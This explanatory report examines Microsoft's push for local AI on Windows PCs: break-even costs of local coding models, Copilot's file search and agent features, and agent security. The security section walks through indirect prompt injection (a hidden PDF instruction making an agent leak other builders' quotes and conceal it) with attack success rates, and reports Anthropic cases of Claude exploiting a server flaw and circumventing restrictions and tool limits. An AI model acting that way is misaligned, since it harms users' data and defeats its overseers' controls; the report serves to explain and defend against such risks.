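Input is harder to estimate, but an independent test gives some idea of the volume. Artificial Analysis' *GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models to balance performance* (2026) reports that Copilot Fusion used 7.2 million tokens per coding task, about half as many as Claude Code with Opus 5.5, which cost $11.42 per task. Opus therefore used about 14 million tokens per task, at an average of roughly $0.79 per million. That is a fifth of Opus's price for new input, so nearly all the tokens must have been cached input. A mix of 94% cached input, 4% new input and 2% output would produce this average at GitHub's prices. Other mixes would too, and Microsoft's model may work differently, but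 these proportions are reasonable for an agent.

With the same mix, 1.5 million tokens of output go with about 3 million of new input and 70 million of cached input:

| Tokens | MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million output | $1.80 | $30 |
| 3 million new input | $0.60 | $15 |
| 70 million cached input | $1.40 | $14 |
| Total | $3.80 | $59 |

The PC also takes about an hour to process the new input, so this assumes a nine-hour day with no pauses. Few developers would use that much. The total is close to the most that one PC can save in a working day compared with running the same model in the cloud.

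### Paying for the memory

The number of days a buyer needs to break even is

N = H ÷ (C − E)

where H is the extra cost of the hardware, C is the daily cloud bill that the PC replaces and E is the cost of a day's electricity. The 128-gigabyte Surface Laptop Ultra costs $2,200 more than the 32-gigabyte version with the same chip. If the laptop draws 100 watts and electricity costs 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, both of which are assumptions, nine hours cost about 18 cents.

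The buyer then saves $3.62 a day and breaks even after 608 working days, or 2.4 years at 250 a year. Someone who would otherwise have bought the cheapest Surface Laptop Ultra pays $3,300 more and breaks even after 3.6 years. Someone who didn't need a new laptop at all has to recover the full $5,900, which takes 6.5 years.

These figures use GitHub's list prices, and its subscription plans make the cloud even cheaper. A developer who works 21 such days a month uses about $80 of cloud tokens. The $39 Pro+ plan covers $70 of that, so the total bill is $49. Even if the developer could cancel the plan and work only on the PC, the saving after electricity would be about $45 a month, and it would take about four years to recover the price of the memory.

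For someone who already owns the machine, a day of local work costs 18 cents in electricity and replaces up to $3.80 of cloud use. These owners have good reason to use the local model for suitable tasks, even though the saving rarely justifies buying the memory.

### Comparing the PC with a frontier model

If the PC replaces Claude Opus 5.5, it saves nearly $59 a day, which covers the cost of the memory in 38 working days. This is the most favorable case for Microsoft's claim, and it could apply to a developer who now sends every task to Opus, including routine ones.

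But most of that saving comes from choosing a smaller model. The developer could switch from Opus to the cloud version of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and save $55 a day without buying anything. Running the smaller model on the PC instead would save less than $4 more a day. Comparing the PC with Opus is fair only if the developer can't use the smaller model in the cloud, for example because a client doesn't allow its code to leave the building. But then the developer usually couldn't use Opus either.

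The saving also depends on how well the local model does the work. It scores about 12 points below Opus on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and the gap may be larger on long tasks. If a developer's time costs $60 an hour, spending one extra hour a day finding and fixing the model's mistakes cancels the whole saving. The comparison is fairest for small jobs with good automated tests, where failures are obvious and the job is easy to rerun.

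### Which assumptions matter most

Each row of the table changes one assumption in the $3.80 example. Years have 250 working days, except in the row for continuous use.

| Assumption | Daily cloud bill | Time to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $3.80 | 2.4 years |
| A quarter of the use | $0.95 | 9.7 years |
| Continuous use, every day of the year | $9.90 | 8 months |
| Five times as much cached input | $9.40 | 1 year |
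| Cloud prices fall by half | $1.90 | 5.1 years |
| GPT-6 Luna as the alternative | $1.83 | 5.3 years |
| Extra memory costs half as much | $3.80 | 1.2 years |

Hours of use matter most because they vary so widely between people. The Indiana Office of Technology estimates that a typical chat takes about 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, which costs about a sixth of a cent on Microsoft's model. A developer who had 100 such chats every working day would need 55 years to recover the $2,200 cost of the memory, even with free electricity. Running an agent day and night would recover that cost within a year. The economic case for local AI therefore depends on the long-running agents that Microsoft wants Windows to host, but there is little evidence so far that this model can do useful work for that long without help.

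Cached input can change the result almost as much. An agent that takes many short steps with a nearly full context rereads far more text than the example assumes. The cloud provider charges for each rereading, while on a PC it only adds time.

The assumption about cloud prices is the hardest to defend over several years. Version 1.1 of the coding model replaced 1.0 after ten weeks, at a list price 73% lower (GitHub, 2026). At the earlier June price, the day's work would have cost about $14 and the memory would have paid for itself in under eight months. Microsoft's price cut more than tripled that time. The price of Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku, fell to a tenth between versions 4.5 and 5.5 for inputs of up to 100,000 tokens.

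Prices can also rise. According to GitHub's price list, the price of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was due to double on 1 December 2026, at the end of a promotion. But a buyer who expects the laptop to pay for itself over three or four years is assuming that cheap coding models will stop getting cheaper.

The time needed to break even is proportional to the price of memory, so a lower price or a good resale value would shorten it. If buyers also need the memory for video editing or virtual machines, only part of its cost is attributable to AI.

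### Measured savings from mixing models

Microsoft and its partners have published large savings from combining models, but these were measured in the cloud. The savings from HydraFusion and Copilot Fusion, for example, came from choosing among cloud models. In Artificial Analysis's test, Copilot Fusion cost $5.59 per task, about half as much as Claude Code with Opus 5.5. Devin Fusion, a rival that combines Opus with GPT-6 Luna, cost $8.00 and used more tokens.

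Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, reports in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve* (2026) that models tuned for a single Microsoft product cut the cost of graphics chips by 50% to 90% in many cases. Microsoft's security system MDASH is designed to give up to 90% of its tasks to a small model and the rest to a larger one. These figures support the idea that much routine work doesn't need the best model. They also show that Microsoft can save this money in its data centres, without anyone having to buy a new PC.

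Shrout's *Unmetered Intelligence*, a commissioned report from the research firm Signal65, makes the boldest claim for mixing local and cloud models. It says that sending each task to a local or cloud model according to its complexity cuts inference costs by a factor of roughly five to ten. If local work is free, a fivefold reduction requires moving the work that accounts for 80% of the spending to the PC, and a tenfold reduction requires moving 90%.

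Moving 80% of requests to the PC is not enough on its own to reach Shrout's range of savings, because the hard requests that stay in the cloud cost more. Suppose a company pays 10 cents for each simple request and $2 for each hard one, and four out of five are simple. Moving every simple request to the PC would cut the bill by 17%. A company that now sends everything to an expensive model could reach Shrout's range, but it would also get most of that saving by using a cheap cloud model. GitHub and Microsoft have not published a measured saving for GitHub Copilot's combination of local and cloud models.

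### Reasons to buy or wait

The cloud has a structural cost advantage. A data centre can read a model's parameters from memory once and use them for many customers' requests at the same time, and it has customers at all hours. A developer's PC usually serves one person and sits idle overnight. The PC is also at a disadvantage when that person wants to run several agents at once, because they all share one chip, while a cloud customer can start more agents.

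Setup also takes time. mniehaus spent three hours getting a graphics card to work inside a virtual machine before starting the installation itself. That machine was unusual, and an RTX Spark laptop should be easier to set up. Still, at $60 an hour, three hours of work would cancel about 50 full days of savings.

Predictable cost is a better argument for the PC. Its owner knows the price in advance, and an agent stuck in a loop overnight can't run up a bill. GitHub lets customers set a spending limit, but GitHub Copilot's paid features stop when a customer reaches it. GitHub also reserves the right to change part of the included usage. On the Pro+ plan, that part is 3,100 of the 7,000 monthly credits.

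A downloaded model also keeps working when a cloud service is unavailable. mniehaus once switched to Claude after trying to buy a GitHub Copilot subscription and finding that Microsoft had stopped accepting new customers because it lacked capacity. Suleyman advises businesses to assume that any model they depend on could disappear. Cloud prices don't matter to people who work without a reliable connection or on networks cut off from the internet, because they can't use the cloud.

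Vijayan argues that developers will experiment and delegate more when each attempt is free. This is plausible, and some of the extra work will be useful. But a buyer shouldn't value all of it at cloud prices, since developers would never have paid for much of it.

The financial case is strongest where local AI needs no new hardware. In a statement quoted by ITmedia, Microsoft said it expects Windows, which has more than 1.6 billion monthly active devices, to "deliver unmetered intelligence at the edge". Most of those PCs can't run the coding model, but many can run a smaller one. When Visual Studio Magazine tried local models to cut GitHub Copilot bills, Phi-4 summarised a five-file project mostly correctly in about 16 seconds, compared with about 20 for Copilot. Running each such request locally saves very little money, but the owner has already paid for the PC.

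## How Copilot reads files and acts on a PC

Most Windows users will not run a coding model, so the plan's value to them depends on what Copilot can do with the files and settings on their PC. Millward reports that, with the user's permission, Copilot will organise files, check the device for faults, troubleshoot problems and carry out workflows. Nová reports in *Copilot toho zvládne víc, poradí si i s místními soubory* that it will also move files and change settings.

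Someone could then ask for "the spreadsheet I had open yesterday" without remembering its name, or tell Copilot that the laptop is slow and let it look for the cause. These features are not yet available, but Windows already has many of the necessary parts, some in preview since 2025.

### From a request to a tax folder

Judging by the tools Windows already has, the tax example from the San Francisco event would probably go like this:

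1. The user asks Copilot to gather the papers for last year's return and allows it to look through the PC.
2. A language model turns the request into a list, such as wage statements, bank interest and receipts for donations.
3. Copilot searches the PC for each item on the list.
4. It opens the likely matches to check the year and the name, because two years' statements from the same bank look almost identical to a search engine.
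5. It copies the right files into a new folder and tells the user what it found and what seems to be missing.

The user gets a folder of documents and still has to prepare the return. Only the second and fourth steps need a language model, and a small local one may be enough to read a bank statement. Herrera reports that Copilot will avoid the cloud when a task doesn't need heavy computation. Quickenden says such tasks include sorting files, adjusting settings and summarising local documents. Working out which deductions the user can claim is harder and would more likely go to a cloud model.

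Leaving out a file would be the most awkward mistake, because a user can easily spot a holiday photo in the tax folder but may not notice that a bank statement is missing.

### Searching by meaning

Windows builds an index so that it doesn't have to open every file during a search. A traditional index records which words appear in which files, so a search for "salary statement" won't find a document that uses the word "payslip" instead.

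Search by meaning usually relies on a small model that turns each passage of text into a vector that represents its meaning. The same model turns the user's query into a vector, and the search returns the passages whose vectors point in the most similar direction. The standard measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|)

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and the query "salary statement" becomes (0.9, 0.1). A payslip at (0.8, 0.2) has a similarity of 0.99 to the query, and a holiday itinerary at (0.1, 0.9) has a similarity of 0.22. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but the calculation is the same.

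The PC has to run every file through the model once, and again whenever the file changes. NPUs are well suited to this long, undemanding work. Microsoft limits search by meaning to Copilot+ PCs, where it covers files in Microsoft 365 (the company's online office service) as well as those on the machine (Kinnestrand, 2025, *Evolving Windows*). Microsoft recommends keeping the PC plugged in until the first round of indexing is finished.

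The index has gaps that matter for the tax example if Copilot relies on it. Microsoft's list of indexed file types includes text, PDF, Word, PowerPoint, Excel and common image formats, but not saved emails or CSV files, which many banks use to export transactions. Windows indexes the entire PC only if the user turns on the "Enhanced" setting; otherwise, it can miss a receipt in an unusual folder. Microsoft has also optimised the search for only six languages: English, French, German, Spanish, Japanese and simplified Chinese.

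### How an agent uses tools

A language model can't move a file itself, so it has to call a tool that can. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, sets a common format for these requests. Connecting 10 agents to 50 applications could take 500 separate integrations without a standard, but it takes 60 implementations with one, because each agent and each application has to support the protocol only once.

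An application that supports MCP provides a server, a small program that offers tools to agents. The agent gets a list of tools from the server, with a description of each tool and the information it requires. To use one, the model writes a structured request, for example to move a particular PDF to the tax folder. The agent's software passes the request to the server, which tries to move the file and returns a confirmation or an error. The model then chooses the next step based on the reply.

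Microsoft announced support for MCP in Windows in 2025. It calls the links to applications "agent connectors", and they don't require a Copilot+ PC, according to *Microsoft's Windows Meets Its AI Moment*. Other companies' agents can also use MCP, and an early example was Manus, a general-purpose agent that builds a website from documents in a local folder. According to Wccftech's *Microsoft Responds To Google's Search App For Windows*, Manus uses MCP to fetch the right documents, so the user doesn't have to upload them. Techzine reported that the feature was in private preview and that users could start it by right-clicking a file.

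### How Copilot operates applications

Many Windows programs, especially older ones, have no connector, but an agent can still operate them as a person would. It takes a screenshot, decides where to click or what to type, and then takes another to check the result. This works with almost any program but is slower than a tool call and more prone to error, because an unexpected pop-up or a moved button can mislead the model.

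Microsoft began testing this approach on local files in November 2025 under the name Copilot Actions. Microsoft's *Making every Windows 11 PC an AI PC* (2025) gives examples such as sorting holiday photos and extracting information from a PDF. The user selects "Take Action" in the Copilot app, attaches any files or folders needed, and describes the task. Copilot then creates a separate desktop and works there, according to Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows Copilot Actions begins rolling out to Windows Insiders* (2025).

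The agent also has its own user account, according to Windows Central's *Shout 'Hey Copilot' to unlock AI features on Windows 11*. The user can do other work, watch the agent's progress or take over. It is unclear how much of Copilot Actions Microsoft will reuse in the Copilot it announced in October.

### When Copilot has to ask

Finding a file and reading it require separate permissions. Ask Copilot, a search box that Microsoft tested on the taskbar, could list apps, files and settings without giving Copilot access to the files' contents.

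Copilot Actions can read and change files, so it has stricter rules. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Makes Every Windows 11 PC an AI Copilot Hub* reports that it is off by default, that the user can see and pause every action, and that sensitive steps need approval. A separate agent in the Settings app also needs permission before it changes anything. A user can tell it "my mouse pointer is too small", and it either recommends the steps or carries them out. According to Microsoft's *Introducing a new generation of Windows experiences* (2025), the agent uses a model on the PC, and Microsoft offered it first to Insiders with Copilot+ PCs that have Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips.

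If the user had to attach files one by one in the tax example, they would have to find them all first, which is the work Copilot is meant to do. Copilot therefore needs permission to search much more widely, which makes it more useful but also exposes more private data if something goes wrong. If it asked before every step, a person who had to approve 40 file copies would probably stop reading the requests. A more sensible arrangement would let Copilot search and copy freely within chosen folders, but make it ask before it deletes, sends or overwrites anything.

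### How often will it work?

Long tasks are difficult because errors accumulate. If a task has n steps, each succeeds with probability p, and a single failure ruins the result, the chance of completing the whole task is pⁿ. An agent that gets 98% of its steps right will complete a 20-step task 67% of the time. At 99.5% per step, that rises to 90%. Agents that notice and correct their mistakes succeed more often than pⁿ.

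By the same calculation, if the tax folder needs 12 documents and Copilot has a 95% chance of finding each one, it will find all 12 only 54% of the time. An incomplete folder could still save the user an hour, provided Copilot clearly lists what it was looking for.

When Microsoft released Copilot Actions for testing, it started with "a narrow set of use cases" while it improved the model's performance. Around the same time, The Decoder judged in *Microsoft wants Copilot to become the main way people interact with Windows* that such agents could not yet control complex software reliably. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so that judgement is a poor guide to what an agent can do at the end of 2026. Even with a better model, reorganising years of files is riskier than turning on Bluetooth, because it takes hundreds of steps instead of one, is harder to undo, and may introduce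 mistakes that the user doesn't discover for months.

### One Copilot app instead of several

The Copilot that Microsoft wants to connect to Windows is new. An overhaul on 25 September 2026 combined Chat, Cowork, Code and the Office apps in one app and added an always-on agent called Autopilot, according to *'A new OS for work'* (Constantin, 2026). A Microsoft blog post, *The New Microsoft Copilot*, describes the change as a move from asking questions to delegating, building and automating. These four activities roughly match Chat, Cowork, Code and Autopilot, respectively.

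Giret (2026) points out in *Microsoft Introduces Unified Copilot Desktop App With Code and Autopilot Features* that Microsoft was following a fashion for AI "super apps". A single app is more practical for an agent because a job often spans what used to be separate apps. Someone might ask a question about a spreadsheet, then want a script to clean it up, and then want the script to run every Monday.

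The September overhaul was mainly for businesses. It gave Copilot more control over Office documents and added features from GitHub Copilot, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft wants Copilot to become an "OS" that writes your documents*. The plan announced in October would extend Copilot to the PC's files and settings. On 22 October, Paul Thurrott's video show covered new tabs, search and learning tools in the Windows 11 version of Copilot. The episode's description, TWiT.tv's *Copilot Evolves Some More*, calls the changes the foundation of a super app, which suggests that the work on Windows was unfinished.

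### The new Windows Search

Windows Search is much further along than Copilot's local features and can already carry out simple commands. A user can type "switch to dark mode" or "turn on Bluetooth" in the taskbar's search box and make the change without opening the Settings app. Search can also adjust the volume, minimise all windows or arrange them side by side. Microsoft plans to let Search send text messages through a connected phone, according to Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft just changed what Windows Search can do on Windows 11*.

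These actions are more limited than an agent's. Each is a single, familiar operation that Microsoft can test in advance, so it should be much more reliable than a series of steps that a model plans itself.

Microsoft also rebuilt the search box with WinUI 3, its current toolkit for Windows interfaces, and says early tests show large improvements in speed and memory use. The new version handles typos and synonyms better. It shows results in a single list because Microsoft's data showed people rarely clicked in the old preview pane. Huculak reports that file previews, web answers and filters will follow later in 2026. Windows Central's *Windows 11's new Search experience raises big questions* reports that Microsoft plans to bring the new Search to the Start menu in 2027, and that none of it requires a Copilot+ PC.

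In *Hands-on with Windows 11's new search experience*, Bowden (2026) tried an earlier update to Windows Search that Microsoft released for testing in July. He found it more accurate and easier to use, and thought Microsoft had finally fixed search. His test came three months before the rebuilt version, so it doesn't cover the new actions.

Copilot will be optional in Search. Users who turn it on will get short answers there and can continue a longer conversation in the Copilot app. Ask Copilot, which looked almost identical, had no way to turn Copilot off. It never left preview, and Microsoft paused testing in the summer of 2026, according to Windows Central's *Copilot is coming to Windows 11's new Search UI later this year*. Making Copilot optional is consistent with Microsoft's promise earlier in the year to reduce the amount of Copilot in Windows.

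### What had reached users by December

The new Search reached Insiders in the Experimental channel on 7 October. By 13 November it was rolling out to the Release Preview channel, usually the last stage before general release (Giret, 2026, *New Windows Search Experience With Inline Actions Comes to Release Preview Insiders*).

At the Ignite conference four days later, Nadella presented Copilot as the "new OS for work" (Kelly, 2026, *Microsoft wants to make Copilot the 'new OS for work'*). Microsoft had already used the phrase for the September redesign. It is a slogan, since Copilot still depends on Windows to store files, run programs and control the PC.

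| Feature | PC required | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| New Windows Search with actions | Any Windows 11 PC | Release Preview from November 2026 |
| Copilot inside Search | Windows 11 PC with the new Search | Promised for some markets later in 2026 |
| Search by meaning | Copilot+ PC | Available |
| Agent in Settings | Copilot+ PC | Testing announced in May 2025 |
| MCP connectors | Any Windows 11 PC | Announced in 2025 |
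| Copilot Actions on local files | Windows 11 PC in the Insider programme | Preview from November 2025 |
| Copilot's use of local files, activity and models | Copilot+ PC | Promised in October 2026 for "the coming months" |

Windows Search and the agent in Settings are part of Windows, so they need no AI subscription. Searching Microsoft 365 files requires an account with that service, and Microsoft charges for Autopilot by usage, as Constantin reports. The cost of Copilot's local features is less clear. Microsoft says in its announcement that local models will help "your tokens go further", which suggests that at least some Copilot work will count towards a bill or an allowance. A user who asks Copilot to sort a folder may therefore pay nothing if a local model does the work, but use up part of that allowance if the request goes to the cloud.

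## Privacy and security risks of agents on a PC

To gather the papers for a tax return, Copilot needs access to bank statements, payslips and whatever else is in the folders it searches. This access is risky because an agent also reads text written by strangers and can often send information out of the PC. The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of these three abilities the "lethal trifecta".

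An ordinary program can have the same access as an agent with less risk, because it treats the contents of a file as data. If a PDF contains the words "send this file to my accountant", a PDF reader only displays them. A language model receives the user's request and the contents of the PDF as one sequence of tokens. Developers can label the PDF as untrusted and train the model to ignore any instructions in it, but the training doesn't always work.

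In a prompt injection attack, an agent mistakes text hidden in a file, message or web page for an instruction. Microsoft calls this cross-prompt injection, and many researchers call it indirect prompt injection because the text comes from something the agent reads rather than from the user. The attacker needs no password and often no malware.

### How a document can cause a leak

Suppose a homeowner's Downloads folder contains three builders' quotes for a new kitchen, and the homeowner asks an agent to compare them. One builder has added invisible text to its PDF, asking any AI that reads it to pass on the other builders' prices.

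1. The agent opens the three quotes, as the homeowner asked.
2. The model reads the invisible text along with the rest and treats it as part of the task.
3. The agent takes the prices from the other two quotes, which it has permission to read.
4. It sends them to the builder.
5. It gives the homeowner an accurate comparison that doesn't mention the message.

The agent never exceeds its permissions, and there is no malware for antivirus software to find. The leak fails if the model ignores the invisible text, or if the agent can't read the other quotes or needs approval to send a message.

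An attack is hard to notice when the agent's final answer gives no sign of it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which most attacks counted only if they were hidden in this way. In one scenario, a marketing email made the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. An attack like this could cost the user money even though no data leaves the PC.

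### Microsoft's own warnings

Before Microsoft gave agents access to local files, its *Securing AI agents on Windows* (16 October 2025) warned that malicious content in a document or on the screen could override an agent's instructions and lead to data theft or malware installation. *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), Microsoft's support page for the settings behind Copilot Actions, repeated the warning and advised people to understand the security implications before turning the features on.

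Only an administrator can turn the features on, but they then apply to everyone who uses the PC. In the first preview, turning on the setting also gave agents permission to read and change files in the Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders.

By 5 December 2025 Microsoft had tightened this rule. Windows now asks for consent by default, and the user can choose whether each agent may access the folders always, only after asking, or never. The choice covers all six folders together, so an agent that needs one PDF from Downloads can also access the family photos. In the kitchen example, the agent's separate user account would not prevent the leak, because all three quotes are in a folder the agent is allowed to read.

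One of Microsoft's stated goals is that users approve "all queries for user data as well as actions taken". The "always" option does not fully meet that goal, though it spares users constant approval requests.

### Attacks on Copilot and Claude Code

Researchers have already found serious flaws in Copilot. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw discovered in 2025 that allowed an attacker to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking on anything. In June 2026, *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) reported another flaw that exposed company files, sensitive emails and two-factor login codes. Stolen codes are particularly dangerous because they can help an attacker get into other accounts, though they usually expire quickly.

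Researchers found the June flaw, despite what Okemwa's headline suggests, and neither report shows that criminals used these methods against real customers. Both flaws also predate the Copilot Microsoft announced in October, which is meant to have wider access to the PC.

Tests of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, show how much results can depend on the attacker. Since mid-August 2026 its default setting has been Auto Mode, which replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic tested the setting's resistance to prompt injection by running 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a targeted attack by Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. The attack began with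 an ordinary request to summarise a web page and never told the model to do anything harmful.

If the 720 runs were independent, zero successes would mean the true success rate for those attacks was probably below about 0.4%. But that limit applies only to attacks like those tested, and a real attacker can keep looking for a different one that works.

### How often attacks succeed

In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). Attacks succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%) and least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%). The success rate was 4.8% against agents that used tools such as email, 3.1% against agents that operated a screen, and 2.5% against coding agents.

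Participants could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers seldom know that much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The models also date from 2025, and the best ones have improved since.

The table compares these results with other tests. The percentages measure different things, so they do not rank the models.

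| Test | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition | 13 models from 2025 | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts |
| *INFUSE*, October 2026 | Average of many models | 19.6% of attacked runs |
| *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, November 2026 | Three small open-weight models | 84% to 90% |
| *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, November 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.7% |
| OpenAI's own test, October 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | 2.9% |
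| Gray Swan's general test | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| Browser test, reported by Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 0% in 129 scenarios |

OpenAI's result shows that injection through files and web pages is harder to stop than direct attacks. According to Cross, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but only 97.13% of indirect ones, so about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded, compared with one direct attack in 10,000.

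The low figures for Claude Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The previous version, Opus 4.8, failed 5.5% of the time after 15 attempts in Gray Swan's test, so the improvement is substantial. But the headline is optimistic, because the browser result covers only Anthropic's own software, and the article also cites OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. In *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor reports successful attacks on the best models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable, but its tests use longer and more realistic office tasks than most.

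An agent that resists most single attacks can still be compromised if attackers keep trying. VentureBeat reported that, on a graphical desktop without safeguards, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, ten attempts would have raised the rate to 86%. The slower rise suggests that some scenarios were easy to attack, while in others nearly every attempt failed. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, so the setting mattered more than the model's average failure rate.

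A small failure rate also matters more when an agent has many users. The expected number of successful attacks is

users × documents per user × share of documents with an attack × success rate

Suppose a million people each have an agent read 100 documents a day, and one document in 100,000 contains an attack. The agents would encounter 1,000 attacks a day, and at GPT-6 Sol's attack success rate of 2.87%, about 29 would succeed. The first three numbers are invented, and nobody knows how common malicious documents will become. But Windows runs on so many PCs that Microsoft has to plan for rare failures.

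### Are local models easier to attack?

Small models' vulnerability to attack is a problem for Microsoft's plan, because a PC usually can't run the models with the strongest defences. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models on producing compliance records from documents with attacks hidden in them. Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all small enough for an ordinary PC, failed 83.8% to 89.7% of the time. OpenAI's older cloud model GPT-4o failed 55.8% of the time.

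These three small models are old, and a newer local model may do much better. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash was not part of this test or the competition. But the competition's results support the general concern about models that anyone can download. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model, 53% succeeded against the open-weight model Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

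Neither a model's size nor its newness reliably predicts on its own how well it resists attacks. In *INFUSE* (2026), GPT-5 failed 26.3% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. A weak model may sometimes avoid failing because it can't carry out the attacker's instructions properly. In the competition, a model's general ability was only weakly linked to its resistance, which suggests that the developer's training methods matter more.

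The failure rate also depends on the kind of attack. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Claude Sonnet 5 failed 2% of the time when the hidden text tried to extract data. Its average failure rate was 10.7%, so most of its failures must have come from other attacks, most likely attempts to make the model report false information. Those attempts succeeded every time against GPT-4o. If the tests covered five kinds of attack and weighted them equally, Sonnet 5 failed about 45% of the falsification tests. A false answer can do harm even if no data leaves the PC. In the kitchen example, the dishonest builder could make the agent recommend the most expensive quote.

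A router that sends a simple task to a local model to save money may send an untrusted document to the model least able to resist an attack. The router would do better to consider where the text came from as well as how hard the task is.

### Mistakes without an attacker

An agent can also cause harm when every instruction is genuine. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, a Microsoft post from October 2026, gives the example of a coding agent updating a website. The agent may need to read the server's configuration to understand how the site works. If it also has permission to change the configuration, it may do so because that is the quickest way to finish, which could break the live site.

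Anthropic found comparable behaviour in its own tests and internal use. In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company reports that Claude:

- used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee
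- used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its own web tool.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact. The last two kinds are the most relevant to a PC, because an agent that can't open a folder may try to access it another way.

Most mistakes on a home PC would be more ordinary. An agent might attach last year's tax return to an email, or delete the only good copy of a photo because it looks like a duplicate. The user can restore the photo if there is a backup, but can't reliably recall the email. If an agent sorts 5,000 files and puts 0.2% of them in the wrong place, the user has ten files to find.

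An agent's average error rate is a fair guide to how often it will make mistakes such as attaching the wrong file. It is a much weaker guide to how often attacks will succeed, because an attacker can search for the cases in which the model fails. Training a model to ignore hidden instructions won't prevent ordinary mistakes. Limits on what the agent can delete or send help with both mistakes and attacks.

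### The history of Recall

Microsoft had already misjudged public trust with Recall, a searchable timeline of a user's activity that it announced in May 2024. Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds and stores it on the PC. Microsoft treated local storage as a privacy advantage, but early testers found that other programs could read the stored data.

According to ITPro's *Third time lucky?*, the original version of Recall left passwords, financial information and private keys in unsecured text files. It also captured credit card and social security numbers. Malware on the PC could have searched the record Recall had already made instead of watching the user for months.

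On 13 June 2024, days before the planned release, Microsoft restricted Recall to Windows Insiders. Its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* said the company wanted more feedback and promised that Recall would decrypt snapshots only when the user signed in. Microsoft postponed the Insider test to October and later delayed it again.

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) described the redesign that September. Microsoft made Recall opt-in, encrypted the snapshots, and moved the sensitive processing into an enclave, an area of memory that the rest of Windows can't read. The user has to unlock Recall with Windows Hello, which checks a face or fingerprint, and access expires after a time. Microsoft said this would restrict malware's attempts to "ride along" with a user who had signed in. SecurityWeek reported that people can also remove Recall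 from Windows entirely.

Microsoft began the wider roll-out of Recall in April 2025. A year later, a researcher showed how to extract a user's activity from the redesigned version once the system was unlocked, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft’s Recall feature raises new security concerns despite overhaul* (2026). The redesign still protects a stolen, locked laptop far better than the original did. But encryption can't fully protect data while someone is using it, and an agent that works for hours needs its data unlocked all that time.

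Recall remains an optional feature of Copilot+ PCs, and its future is uncertain. GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft's Windows Recall still raises security* cites a January 2026 report that Microsoft was rethinking both Recall and its wider push to put AI in Windows. The underlying difficulty, according to GeekWire, is that data convenient enough for the user to search is hard to secure completely.

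Kaspersky's *Should you disable Microsoft Recall in 2025?* recommends turning off or removing Recall for people who handle other people's information on screen, use disappearing messages, or live with nosy relatives. In the first two cases, Recall can capture information from people who never agreed to be recorded. For example, a friend's disappearing message can survive as a snapshot on the recipient's PC.

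Microsoft changed its approach with agents by publishing the risks before testing began, leaving the features off and trying them on volunteers first. *Microsoft tries to head off the “novel security risks” of Windows 11* takes this as a sign that the company learned from Recall. Critics saw Recall as confirmation that data can be unsafe without leaving a PC, and that public pressure can delay a feature and improve its design.

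### What stays on the PC and what leaves

Local AI has a privacy advantage because a cloud service can't leak files it never receives. Microsoft's *Manage Recall* says that Recall needs no internet connection to save or analyse snapshots, and that neither Microsoft nor a company's IT administrators can view them.

The advantage is smaller for an agent that uses both local and cloud models. The table combines Microsoft's description of Recall with the behaviour of GitHub Copilot and of agents in general.

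| Activity | What stays on the PC | What can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Recall saves and searches snapshots | Snapshots and their analysis | Text or pictures the user sends to another app |
| A developer selects the local coding model | The main request and the code it needs | Sign-in data and background jobs, such as writing commit messages |
| GitHub Copilot's Auto setting picks a cloud model | The original files | The request and copies of the relevant code |
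| A local agent uses the web | The model's calculations | Searches, page requests and anything the agent types into a form |

Running the model locally does not protect against prompt injection if the agent can send messages. In the kitchen example, the builder would receive the prices whether the model ran on the PC or in a data centre.

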